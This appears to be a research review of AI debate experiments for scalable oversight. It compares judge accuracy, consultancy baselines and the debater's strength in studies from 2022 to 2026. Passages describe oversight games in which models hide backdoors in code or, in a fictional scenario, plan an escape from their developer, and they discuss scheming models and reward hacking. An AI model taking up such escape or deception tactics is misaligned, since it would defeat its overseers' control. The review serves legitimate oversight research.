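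Careless writing is not an obvious explanation. Members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals out of ten, and each type averaged above 7. They found that 90% of the rebuttals supporting right answers, and 85% of those supporting wrong ones, responded to the opposing argument. However, in a survey after the single-turn experiment, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

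### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. This time the judges could not open the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and up to 250 characters of excerpts per turn, which the debaters chose and the software marked as genuine. Judges could question both debaters and decided when to stop, on average after 2.7 rounds. The baseline was consultancy with a human expert.

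With human experts arguing, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 21 percentage points. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 debated badly, and Michael and colleagues had evidence for it. GPT-4 revealed about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. It was also a poor consultant when assigned a wrong answer. Judges chose the right answer 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when GPT-4 defended the right answer. Human consultants defending wrong answers deceived the judge 40% of the time. Because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, its consultancies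 were easier to judge, which made it harder for debate to do better.

But the experiment was too small to show that the debaters' skill explained the difference. The interval for GPT-4 runs from about 15 points worse with debate to 10 points better, so a benefit as large as the one with human debaters is just possible. The effect of debate was 12 points higher with human debaters than with GPT-4, but the interval for that gap runs from about –4 to 28. The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, and the participants changed over those months. After adjusting for differences between judges, the advantage of human debate over human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

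### Language models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, February 2024) kept the hidden story but had language models do the debating. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds and had the same overall word limit as consultancies. A tool checked every quotation. The judges were language models and 21 people who had passed a screening.

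The human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question. The researchers tested the question-only condition separately, on other questions. For the best language-model judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The 54% was measured after the judge had listened to a consultant, although Quanta Magazine described it as the result of "debate-free tests". The 10-point difference between debate and consultancy for human judges is based on 953 judgments in the main test, and has a margin of about five points either way if those judgments are treated as independent. The true margin is probably wider because the judges all worked through the same 47 questions.

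Khan and colleagues also varied the strength of the debaters. They made 20 debaters from four models by changing the number of drafts and having some debaters revise their arguments after criticism. A tournament gave each debater an Elo rating based on how often it persuaded the judge, whether or not it was right. Each then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when the debaters had higher ratings, because greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

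This is the best evidence in these studies that stronger debaters help, because the task and judge stayed the same. But it doesn't isolate skill at arguing, because the underlying model affected the ratings most and stronger debaters also quoted more verified text. Human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo, but the questions were different. They were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though those debaters' ratings were further apart than the ratings of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

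Khan and colleagues' first experiment with human judges makes it harder to argue that the models had to improve before debate could work. It used GPT-4-32k, the version with which debate had failed for Michael and colleagues, and took the model's first draft each time. Debate still beat consultancy over 567 judgments. In all their experiments with GPT-4 models, human judges were right in 86% to 92% of the debates in which they asked no questions. Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, also found a benefit without selecting for persuasiveness. The earlier failure with GPT-4 may therefore have come from the prompts, the format, the judges or chance.

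### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the judge needed the arguments by giving GPT-4-Turbo the debaters' quotations, their arguments, or both. It was most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their single-turn experiment.

The 2024 result therefore reversed the 2022 result less than it seems to. In 2022 the comparison group already had the extracts that the opposing writers had chosen, which are an important part of what a debate provides. The unaided judges in 2024 had neither the story nor any quotations from it, so almost any evidence could help them. If Khan and colleagues had used quotations alone as the baseline, they would have reported that adding arguments made the model judge worse.

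People might use arguments better than GPT-4-Turbo did, and the researchers did not run this comparison with human judges. But 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues also had null results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than a single model answering directly. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 could not weigh the arguments well enough and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

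*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, July 2024) reported such a test. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four language models judged 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three of the tasks had an article that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or on their own. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than on its own. All four did best when they could read the article.

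Five other tasks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on these too, but the comparison with the judge's own answers gave mixed results:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

The GPT-3.5 result would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The difference on the remaining task, which used images, was not significant either (p = 0.11), but 128 questions are too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

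Stronger debaters again led to more accurate judgments, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found and appeared mostly when the article was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. Often the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. In Khan and colleagues' study, by contrast, when human judges were wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of those debates. This difference may explain the smaller effect, because a stronger debater can find better quotations but may not be able to help a judge who fails to follow a correct objection.

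The nine tasks also differ in subject and difficulty, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of hiding the text. Kenton and colleagues tested the same science questions, GPQA, with and without hidden text. But in the version with hidden text, the debaters read an expert's explanation of the right answer, so they knew more than in the other version.

### What changed from one study to the next

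| | April to October 2022 | October 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to February 2024 | February to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers in both | Freelance writers, then mostly experienced debaters, with GPT-4 tested separately | People and GPT-4, then mainly GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, then Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Turns | One, then two | Two, then as many as the judge wanted | Average of 2.7, then three | Three in both |
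| Verified quotations | Yes in both | Yes in both | Yes in both | Yes, then on three of nine tasks |
| Judge's access to the text | Whole story in both | Whole story, then excerpts only | Excerpts only in both | Excerpts only, then nothing hidden on six of nine tasks |
| Time limit | 90 seconds, then five minutes | Five minutes, then no limit but a small penalty for each extra round | No short limit in either | Not relevant to model judges |
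| Main baseline | Story with extracts in both | Story with extracts, then consultancy | Consultancy, then also the judge's unaided answer | The same two, then also a consultant who chooses its answer |
| Judges | Crowd workers, then selected freelancers | Freelancers, then debaters and researchers | Debaters and researchers, then screened annotators and models | People and models, then models only |

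The result changed between October 2022 and 2023, and so did every row of the table except the one for verified quotations. Michael and colleagues named three differences that might explain why debate worked for them: their debates were longer, judges could ask questions, and judges could not read the story.

Longer debates are an unlikely explanation, given the results of later tests. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and language-model judges were most accurate after one or two. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Neither study tested the number of rounds with human judges, and 44% of the judges Khan and colleagues surveyed thought that more than three rounds would be useful. Questions from the judge did not seem to matter much either, since human judges were equally accurate with and without them.

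The hidden story, the new baseline and the more skilled debaters are still possible explanations. The hidden story has the most support, because debate helped most consistently on tasks with hidden text, whichever models took part, but none of these studies hid the story while keeping everything else the same.

Researchers could run that experiment without a stronger language model, because the arguments from 2022 are public. They could recruit new judges who cannot open the story, then show one group the arguments and extracts and another group only the extracts. If the arguments now helped, the null result would have depended on letting judges read the story. If they still didn't, the researchers could repeat the test with arguments by skilled debaters, which wouldn't need a stronger model either.

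### Whether consultancy is a fair baseline

Most of the positive results compare debate with consultancy. Since the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time. Kenton and colleagues thought this probably made consultancy a weak baseline. Michael and colleagues had chosen it as a worst case of RLHF, in which human raters can't tell true answers from false ones and reward whatever sounds convincing. They acknowledged that a real model might be right more than half the time. Their scoring system also penalised judges for each extra round, and with human consultants the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence at the start.

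Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed letting the model choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. Roger argued that this could work even with a model that might be scheming, because if the right answer is usually easier to defend, a model trying to convince the judge will usually choose it.

Akbir Khan, who led the persuasiveness study, replied that non-expert judges would struggle to tell truth from lies this way. He said he could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who read only one might accept it, but a judge in a debate would have to compare the two.

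In November 2022, a month after the two-turn null result, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* found that people using a single unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided. Kenton and colleagues considered the experiment similar to open consultancy. The tasks differed from those in the debate experiments, but the result shows that at least one model of that year could help people answer hard questions.

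For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues selected the consultancies in which the model had defended the answer it would have chosen itself. They compared these with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's choice and the other opposes it. The model's choice was right on 88% of questions with hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on the questions with hidden text. On the rest, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in open debate.

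Average accuracy can hide this advantage. If the model chooses correctly 84% of the time, then for each point of accuracy debate loses on those questions, it has to gain more than five points on the other 16% to improve the average. If the model is right 95% of the time, debate has to gain more than 19. As models improve, debate could therefore look worse on average even if it catches the same share of their mistakes. A developer who mainly wants to catch mistakes might still prefer it.

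Roger did not think this experiment tested his proposal. In a forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, he wrote that the main question was whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would argue for what it believed, and that answering it would probably require fine-tuning. Khan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that such a model would, because selecting consultants' arguments for persuasiveness made those for wrong answers more convincing relative to those for right ones.

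### What a sequence of studies can establish

Michael et al. and Khan et al. each provided a sound positive result, and one is enough to refute the claim that debate can never help people answer hard reading questions. To show that the 2022 null results have expired, researchers would have to repeat the same comparison with more capable participants and get a different answer, and none of them did. The closest test was the one with quotations alone, and the arguments still did not help there.

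The order of the studies also affects how much they can show. Researchers in the later studies knew the earlier results and changed what seemed to have gone wrong. The studies were not independent attempts, since Bowman, a co-author of both 2022 papers, also worked on the studies led by Michael and Khan. Khan and colleagues recommended QuALITY for testing debate after failing to find a benefit on other tasks. This is a reasonable way to find a design that works, but it usually changes several things at once, and researchers are more likely to stop once they get a positive result, so the final success can't be credited to any one change. When Kenton and colleagues, a separate team at Google DeepMind, tried a wider range of tasks, the benefit was small or absent where nothing was hidden from the judge.

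Khan and colleagues had suggested that stronger models might make debate work on such tasks. Kenton and colleagues' results with newer models gave that idea little support, but they offered other explanations. Developers fine-tune models to answer questions directly, which may leave them poorly prepared to judge debates, and nobody had trained the debaters in this experiment to win. Researchers can test these explanations by fine-tuning the judge or training the debaters while keeping the task and baseline fixed. They can test the effect of capability in the same way, by changing the strength of one participant at a time.

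## Experiments that vary the strength of critics and judges

Some researchers have varied the participants' capability within a single experiment while keeping the task and procedure the same. This tests more directly whether a null result has expired.

In an early experiment with critics of varying strength, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five OpenAI language models of increasing capability to summarise part of a text and to criticise such summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful criticism, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. Human labellers found nothing wrong with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and more than 30% of the best models'. When each model criticised its own summaries, the improvement in criticism outweighed the added difficulty, so larger models more often wrote a helpful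 criticism of a flawed summary.

When Saunders and colleagues asked models to rewrite a summary in response to criticism, the larger models improved it but the small ones barely did. A test of only the small models would have found a real null result, but one that didn't hold for larger models. Saunders and colleagues still had no strong reason to think that criticism would always improve with scale. The trend was less clear on their artificial tasks, and they found no clear sign that larger models were better at putting into words the flaws they could detect.

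### Ratings for overseers and the systems they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured both sides of this contest in four games. They used up to 14 language models, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025. In each game an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which sixth player is secretly eliminating them.
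- In Debate, the overseer is the judge and the opponents are the debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a fictional AI plans its escape from the company that built it, and a monitor plans how to stop it. Another model narrates the story and decides who won.

The researchers matched overseers of every strength with opponents of every strength and recorded how often the overseer won. They then gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role, choosing the ratings that best reproduced the results under the formula used in chess:

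P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal, about a 24% chance if its rating is 200 points lower, and about a 9% chance if it is 400 points lower.

Finally, they compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that depends on people's votes. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while models were too weak to play it, then rise, then level off once more ability no longer helped. A simple counting game showed this pattern. In the four oversight games, the effect of capability depended on the game and on who had it:

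| Game | Effect of a stronger overseer | Effect of a stronger opponent | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer wins more | Opponent wins more, but the effect is smaller | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer wins more | Little change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Small gain for the overseer | Large gain for the opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer wins more | Little change | 9.4% |

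The last column gives projections from the fitted lines. The Arena scores of the models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The projections also allow oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the overseer succeeds 50% of the time in one step and about 58% in two. Without that advantage, it succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two.

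Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate generally falls as the gap widens. In Debate it settles near 50%, which a judge could achieve by guessing. Debate's 51.7% is therefore close to chance, and it is higher than the rates for the other games partly because guessing almost never wins them.

The line for opponents in Backdoor Code is steep because stronger models won more often, and they did so because they were better at producing a backdoor that worked at all. The overseer was just as likely to catch a working backdoor whichever model had written it. The advantage of a stronger opponent might therefore be much smaller among models that can all write a working backdoor.

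In Debate, the judge's capability was what mattered. Engels and colleagues did not test the same judges without a debate, so stronger judges may have done better only because they knew more of the answers. The results therefore don't show whether debate would start to help a judge it had previously failed to help.

### Five pairs of debater and judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds the missing comparison. A model writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model acts as critic, arguing that the solution is correct or incorrect. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the main baseline, open consultancy, the model explains its own solution and there is no critic. The researchers also tested judges that saw only the solution.

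They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for incorrect solutions, for example, is high only if the judge finds most of them and seldom marks correct solutions as incorrect. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The gains below are in hundredths of a point. The critic's advantage is its macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the solution, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

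| Debater and judge | Task | Critic's advantage | Gain from debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | about +19 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | about +18 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | about +12 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | about +1 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
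| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | about −6 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |

The two null results are informative because each code experiment used nearly 1,000 problems, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.6 points for the smaller Qwen pair and 3.3 points for the gpt-oss pair. Where debate did help, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, wrongly approved solutions fell from 18.3% of all cases to 8.3%. Approving wrong solutions is especially harmful in training, where it rewards a model for bad work.

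Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that gained, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which this experiment did not test.

The judge's own ability at the task does not explain which pairs gained. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, but not gpt-oss-20B, which could solve 59% of the programming problems. The tasks differ in difficulty, but gpt-oss-20B was also the best of the three code judges at assessing a solution without help, so a weak judge is unlikely to explain its null result.

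The researchers proposed instead that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says rather than just summarise it.

### Does the judge have to check?

The table supports the condition about the critic's advantage, but the researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a law. Even if the advantage had nothing to do with the gain, there would be a one in ten chance that the three pairs that gained were the three with the largest advantages. The researchers also looked at other possible predictors, which makes it more likely that one would fit the results by chance. The condition is more credible because the simple model of critique predicts it for any judge who can't tell good criticism from bad.

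The evidence that checking matters is weaker. Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and recorded whether judges who reached the right verdict had done any checking of their own. For the three pairs that gained, these judges had done so in at least 91% of the debates. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for the smaller Qwen pair it fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked how reliably Claude Opus had applied the labels.

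The transcripts contain clear examples of both kinds of behaviour. In one problem about building a tree, the critic pointed out that a program accepted impossible inputs. The Qwen3.5-35B judge checked this claim on a small example that neither debater had used and found that the program failed. In another problem, the critic correctly told gpt-oss-20B that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge cited a nonexistent line of code that handled this case and approved the program with 99% confidence.

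Still, both conditions held for the same three pairs and failed for the other two, so the experiment can't show that checking matters separately. The gpt-oss critic was also about six points worse than its judge, according to the published error rates, though the paper calls the difference slight. On average, a judge who always followed that critic would have done worse than one who ignored it.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a forum post updated in June, gives a further reason for doubt. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder questions, which would explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, although the judge had been told to verify the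 solution for itself.

If so, the critic's advantage alone may explain the gains. The method would then be easy to predict but less useful for safety, because a judge who copies an accurate critic produces good labels only while the critic is honest.

### Replacing only the judge

The cleanest test of capability in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is in an appendix. The researchers took the saved code transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and had Qwen3.5-122B judge them in place of Qwen3.5-35B. The problems, solutions and arguments were identical. They also tried both judges with a simpler prompt. The gains from debate over consultancy were:

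| | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | +14.0 | +3.3 |
| Simpler prompt | +7.3 | +1.9 (not significant) |

With a stronger judge, most of the benefit disappeared because that judge was better at assessing a solution without a critic. With the original prompt, it scored 0.80 on solutions alone, compared with 0.66 for the weaker judge. Debate's accuracy changed little, with a macro-F1 between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four cases.

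Here a positive result nearly disappeared when the judge improved, which is the reverse of the usual argument that null results expire. A researcher who had tested only the stronger judge with the simpler prompt would have reported a null result. That result would be weak evidence about cases where the solutions are too hard for the judge to assess alone. A better critic might also restore the benefit, but the researchers did not upgrade the critic separately.

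The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's explanation and work through its own example, which sometimes led the judge to report faults that did not exist. In one case the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for an error that a line in the program prevented. The simpler prompt raised the weaker judge's scores in consultancy and when it saw only the solution, but barely changed its scores in debate. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore depended on a prompt that lowered the baseline.

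The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because the model more often returned verdicts that the software could not read. Debate gave this pair no significant benefit with either prompt, so the prompt's wording does not obviously explain the null result.

The researchers also tried a newer judge, Qwen3.5-4B, for the smaller Qwen pair, which could have shown whether that null result would expire. They did not report the scores because the judge got stuck repeating itself so often.

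### The same models on code and mathematics

The June update added mathematics problems, with a result that complicates any simple threshold. Debate now seemed to help the gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code. Elasky and colleagues gave the scores for each format, from which both of these gains follow:

| Pair | Subject | Gain over consultancy | Gain over a judge who sees only the solution |
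|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pair | Code | +14.0 | +17.2 |
| Larger Qwen pair | Mathematics | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss pair | Code | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss pair | Mathematics | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Smaller Qwen pair | Code | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Smaller Qwen pair | Mathematics | +3.4 | −5.0 |

The post describes debate as working once the judge is above a capability threshold, which the authors say depends on the domain. If the threshold were the same for every domain, gpt-oss-20B would have to be below it for code and above it for mathematics.

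The last column suggests a simpler interpretation. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution and 0.682 after the proposer had explained it. Debate brought the score back to 0.746. The critic seems to have undone the harm from a one-sided explanation, which a developer could have avoided by leaving the explanation out. For this pair, debate did no better than the judge's unaided verdict in either subject.

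The paper's analysis of the transcripts fits this account. Full consultancy led judges to agree with wrong answers much more often than debate or the solution alone did. The smaller Qwen pair had the same problem on mathematics, where full debate also scored below the solution alone.

A claim such as "debate works for models above this level" is too vague to test, because an advocate can choose a task or baseline on which debate already seems to work.

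### Objections to the metric and the format

A commenter on the post, whom the authors addressed as Julian and who had worked on earlier debate experiments, worried that macro-F1 favoured debate. Judges in consultancy tend to approve most answers, and macro-F1 penalises one-sided verdicts even when they are no less informative. If half of the answers are correct, a judge who approves answers at random scores 0.50 when approving half of them and about 0.40 when approving 90%.

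Elasky and colleagues accepted that this could happen and calculated how much it mattered. For the larger Qwen pair on code, judges approved 79.0% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges with the same approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, whereas the observed difference was 14 points. Elasky and colleagues also used Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers a judge approves plus the share of incorrect answers it rejects, minus one. A random judge scores zero on average, whatever its approval rate. On this measure all five gains were still significant, including the two on mathematics.

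This reply answers the objection that the metric created the effect, but the size of the effect still depends on the metric. On mathematics, the larger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of ordinary accuracy. On logic puzzles, Gemini and Claude Opus gained about 11 points of accuracy, much closer to their gains in macro-F1.

Julian's other objection was that the experiment did not test adversarial debate. The critic could agree with the proposer, so the format seemed to him like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that assesses answers with some extra steps. He argued that researchers need to know what happens when the debaters are opponents if debate is to be used for scalable oversight. The authors agreed that their format was not adversarial. They had chosen it to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and said they wanted to test both kinds of debate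 under the pressure of training.

This objection limits what we can conclude from either the gains or the null results about debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because nobody in this experiment had to defend a lie. The results apply better to the narrower question of whether a judge benefits from an independent critic.

Another commenter noted that every critic and judge came from the same family of models. Such models may understand each other's reasoning unusually well, but they may also miss the same errors. The authors thought shared errors were the more likely effect and planned to test pairs from different families. If they are right, a null result for a same-family pair could disappear when the critic comes from another developer, even if that critic is no more capable overall.

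### People and language models as judges

Carro and colleagues used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters throughout and changed the judges. The judges assessed claims on ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The study collected judgments from 507 people across five experiments, but the main comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a single consultant, each judging one claim.

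After the debate, 19 people changed from a wrong answer to the right one and four changed from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In consultancy, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to a wrong one. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement within the debate group is good evidence that reading a debate can correct mistakes. It is less clear that people ended up reliable, because with 92 judgments, the 95% interval around the final 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores are too close to distinguish in a study of this size.

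Language models judging the same debates gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), and Claude fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Three other proprietary models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Two results seem to conflict with Carro and colleagues' tentative suggestion that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. On that account, Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to the debaters to learn from them, and the small open models too weak to follow them. But GPT-5.2, a later and generally stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4, should have been even closer to the debaters, and it improved. Human judges also improved, though they presumably had the largest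 gap.

The results also changed when the researchers prompted the judges with a true or false belief about the general topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had gained nothing before, improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while GPT-5.2 no longer improved significantly. Each model's underlying capability was the same in both conditions, but the beliefs changed how much room it had to improve. Without them, most of the proprietary models already answered at least 85% of the questions correctly.

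The debater in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* was a much older model, GPT-4o. It debated 121 claims about COVID-19, and the human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views on the subject. Over 448 debates, their accuracy rose by seven points from 63.2%, while consultancy slightly lowered it. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2), mainly because they also improved in consultancy.

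People gained 16 points from debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 7 in the other study, but they started with far fewer right answers and judged different claims. Neither study compared weaker and stronger debaters on the same claims, so the larger gain is not evidence that better debaters helped.

The 2025 study also tested language models as judges, and their capability made almost no difference to their accuracy. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, 70.7%. Prompting GPT-4o to take on the background and beliefs of one of the human participants had a larger effect, raising its accuracy to between 77% and 79%.

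Qwen2.5-7B was a judge in both studies, with opposite results. On the COVID-19 claims, it was 19 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, it became less accurate after reading debates between stronger models, and the drop was significant in some conditions. That later study compared the judge with its own earlier answers, not with consultancy. The COVID-19 debaters also had reference sources to cite, while those in the later study relied on what they already knew. So a null result for one judge can fail to hold for the same model once the debaters have evidence to show it.

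## Experiments that train models to debate

In most debate experiments so far, researchers prompted already trained models to argue and counted how often the judge was right. Irving and colleagues had instead proposed in 2018 to train a model by having it play the debate game against itself, with the judge's verdict as the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined whether debate would produce better reward labels but did not train a model on those labels.

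The difference matters because a model in training learns to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a judge approves 30% of ordinary wrong answers, with or without a critic. It approves 90% of wrong answers that contain a certain trick, but only 30% if a critic points the trick out. If an untrained model uses the trick in 1% of its wrong answers, the critic lowers the approval rate by only 0.6 points, and an experiment would need more than 90,000 judgments per arm to detect that. But training rewards the trick, and once it appears in 90% of wrong answers, the critic lowers the approval rate by 54 points.

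There could therefore be a large benefit in training even when prompting experiments find none. A positive result from prompting could also be misleading, because a prompted critic hasn't yet had a chance to learn tricks of its own.

### Early training runs

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic fall 2023 debate progress update*, described training models based on Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing its opponent's, because debaters in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with each other. Training made the debaters more convincing. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the right answers. Stronger debaters had no large effect on accuracy, and Radhakrishnan thought this was probably "downstream of the capability levels of current models".

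*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, published the following year by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, partly tested this reading that the result depends on model capability. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the same kind of task. The model wrote two versions of each speech and learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side. This training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in a similar way became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

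The debaters' capability was probably not the obstacle in 2023, since such a small model would have been unlikely to overcome it. The judge's capability may still be the explanation, because Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and fine-tuned it on human judgments.

Rebuttals contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when it read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. One-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, worked as well as two-turn debates. Debaters quoted 96% more words from the story after this stage of training. The judge may therefore have gained mainly from seeing more evidence, as in the earlier experiments with hidden stories.

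Both studies assigned each debater an answer to defend and measured the judge's accuracy, so they could not show whether training with debate improves a model's own answers.

### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Training worked as follows:

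1. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as the generator. It reasons privately, then writes a solution that the other participants can see.
2. The same network, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the solution and writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stays frozen throughout, judges whether the final answer is right. The researchers sample its verdict eight times.
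4. The generator's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.
5. Both roles' rewards update the shared network.

The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge sees the solution without a critique. In another run, the reward came from the true answers, which gave an approximate ceiling. The other runs used the true answers only to measure results. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

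To track the judge's performance, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

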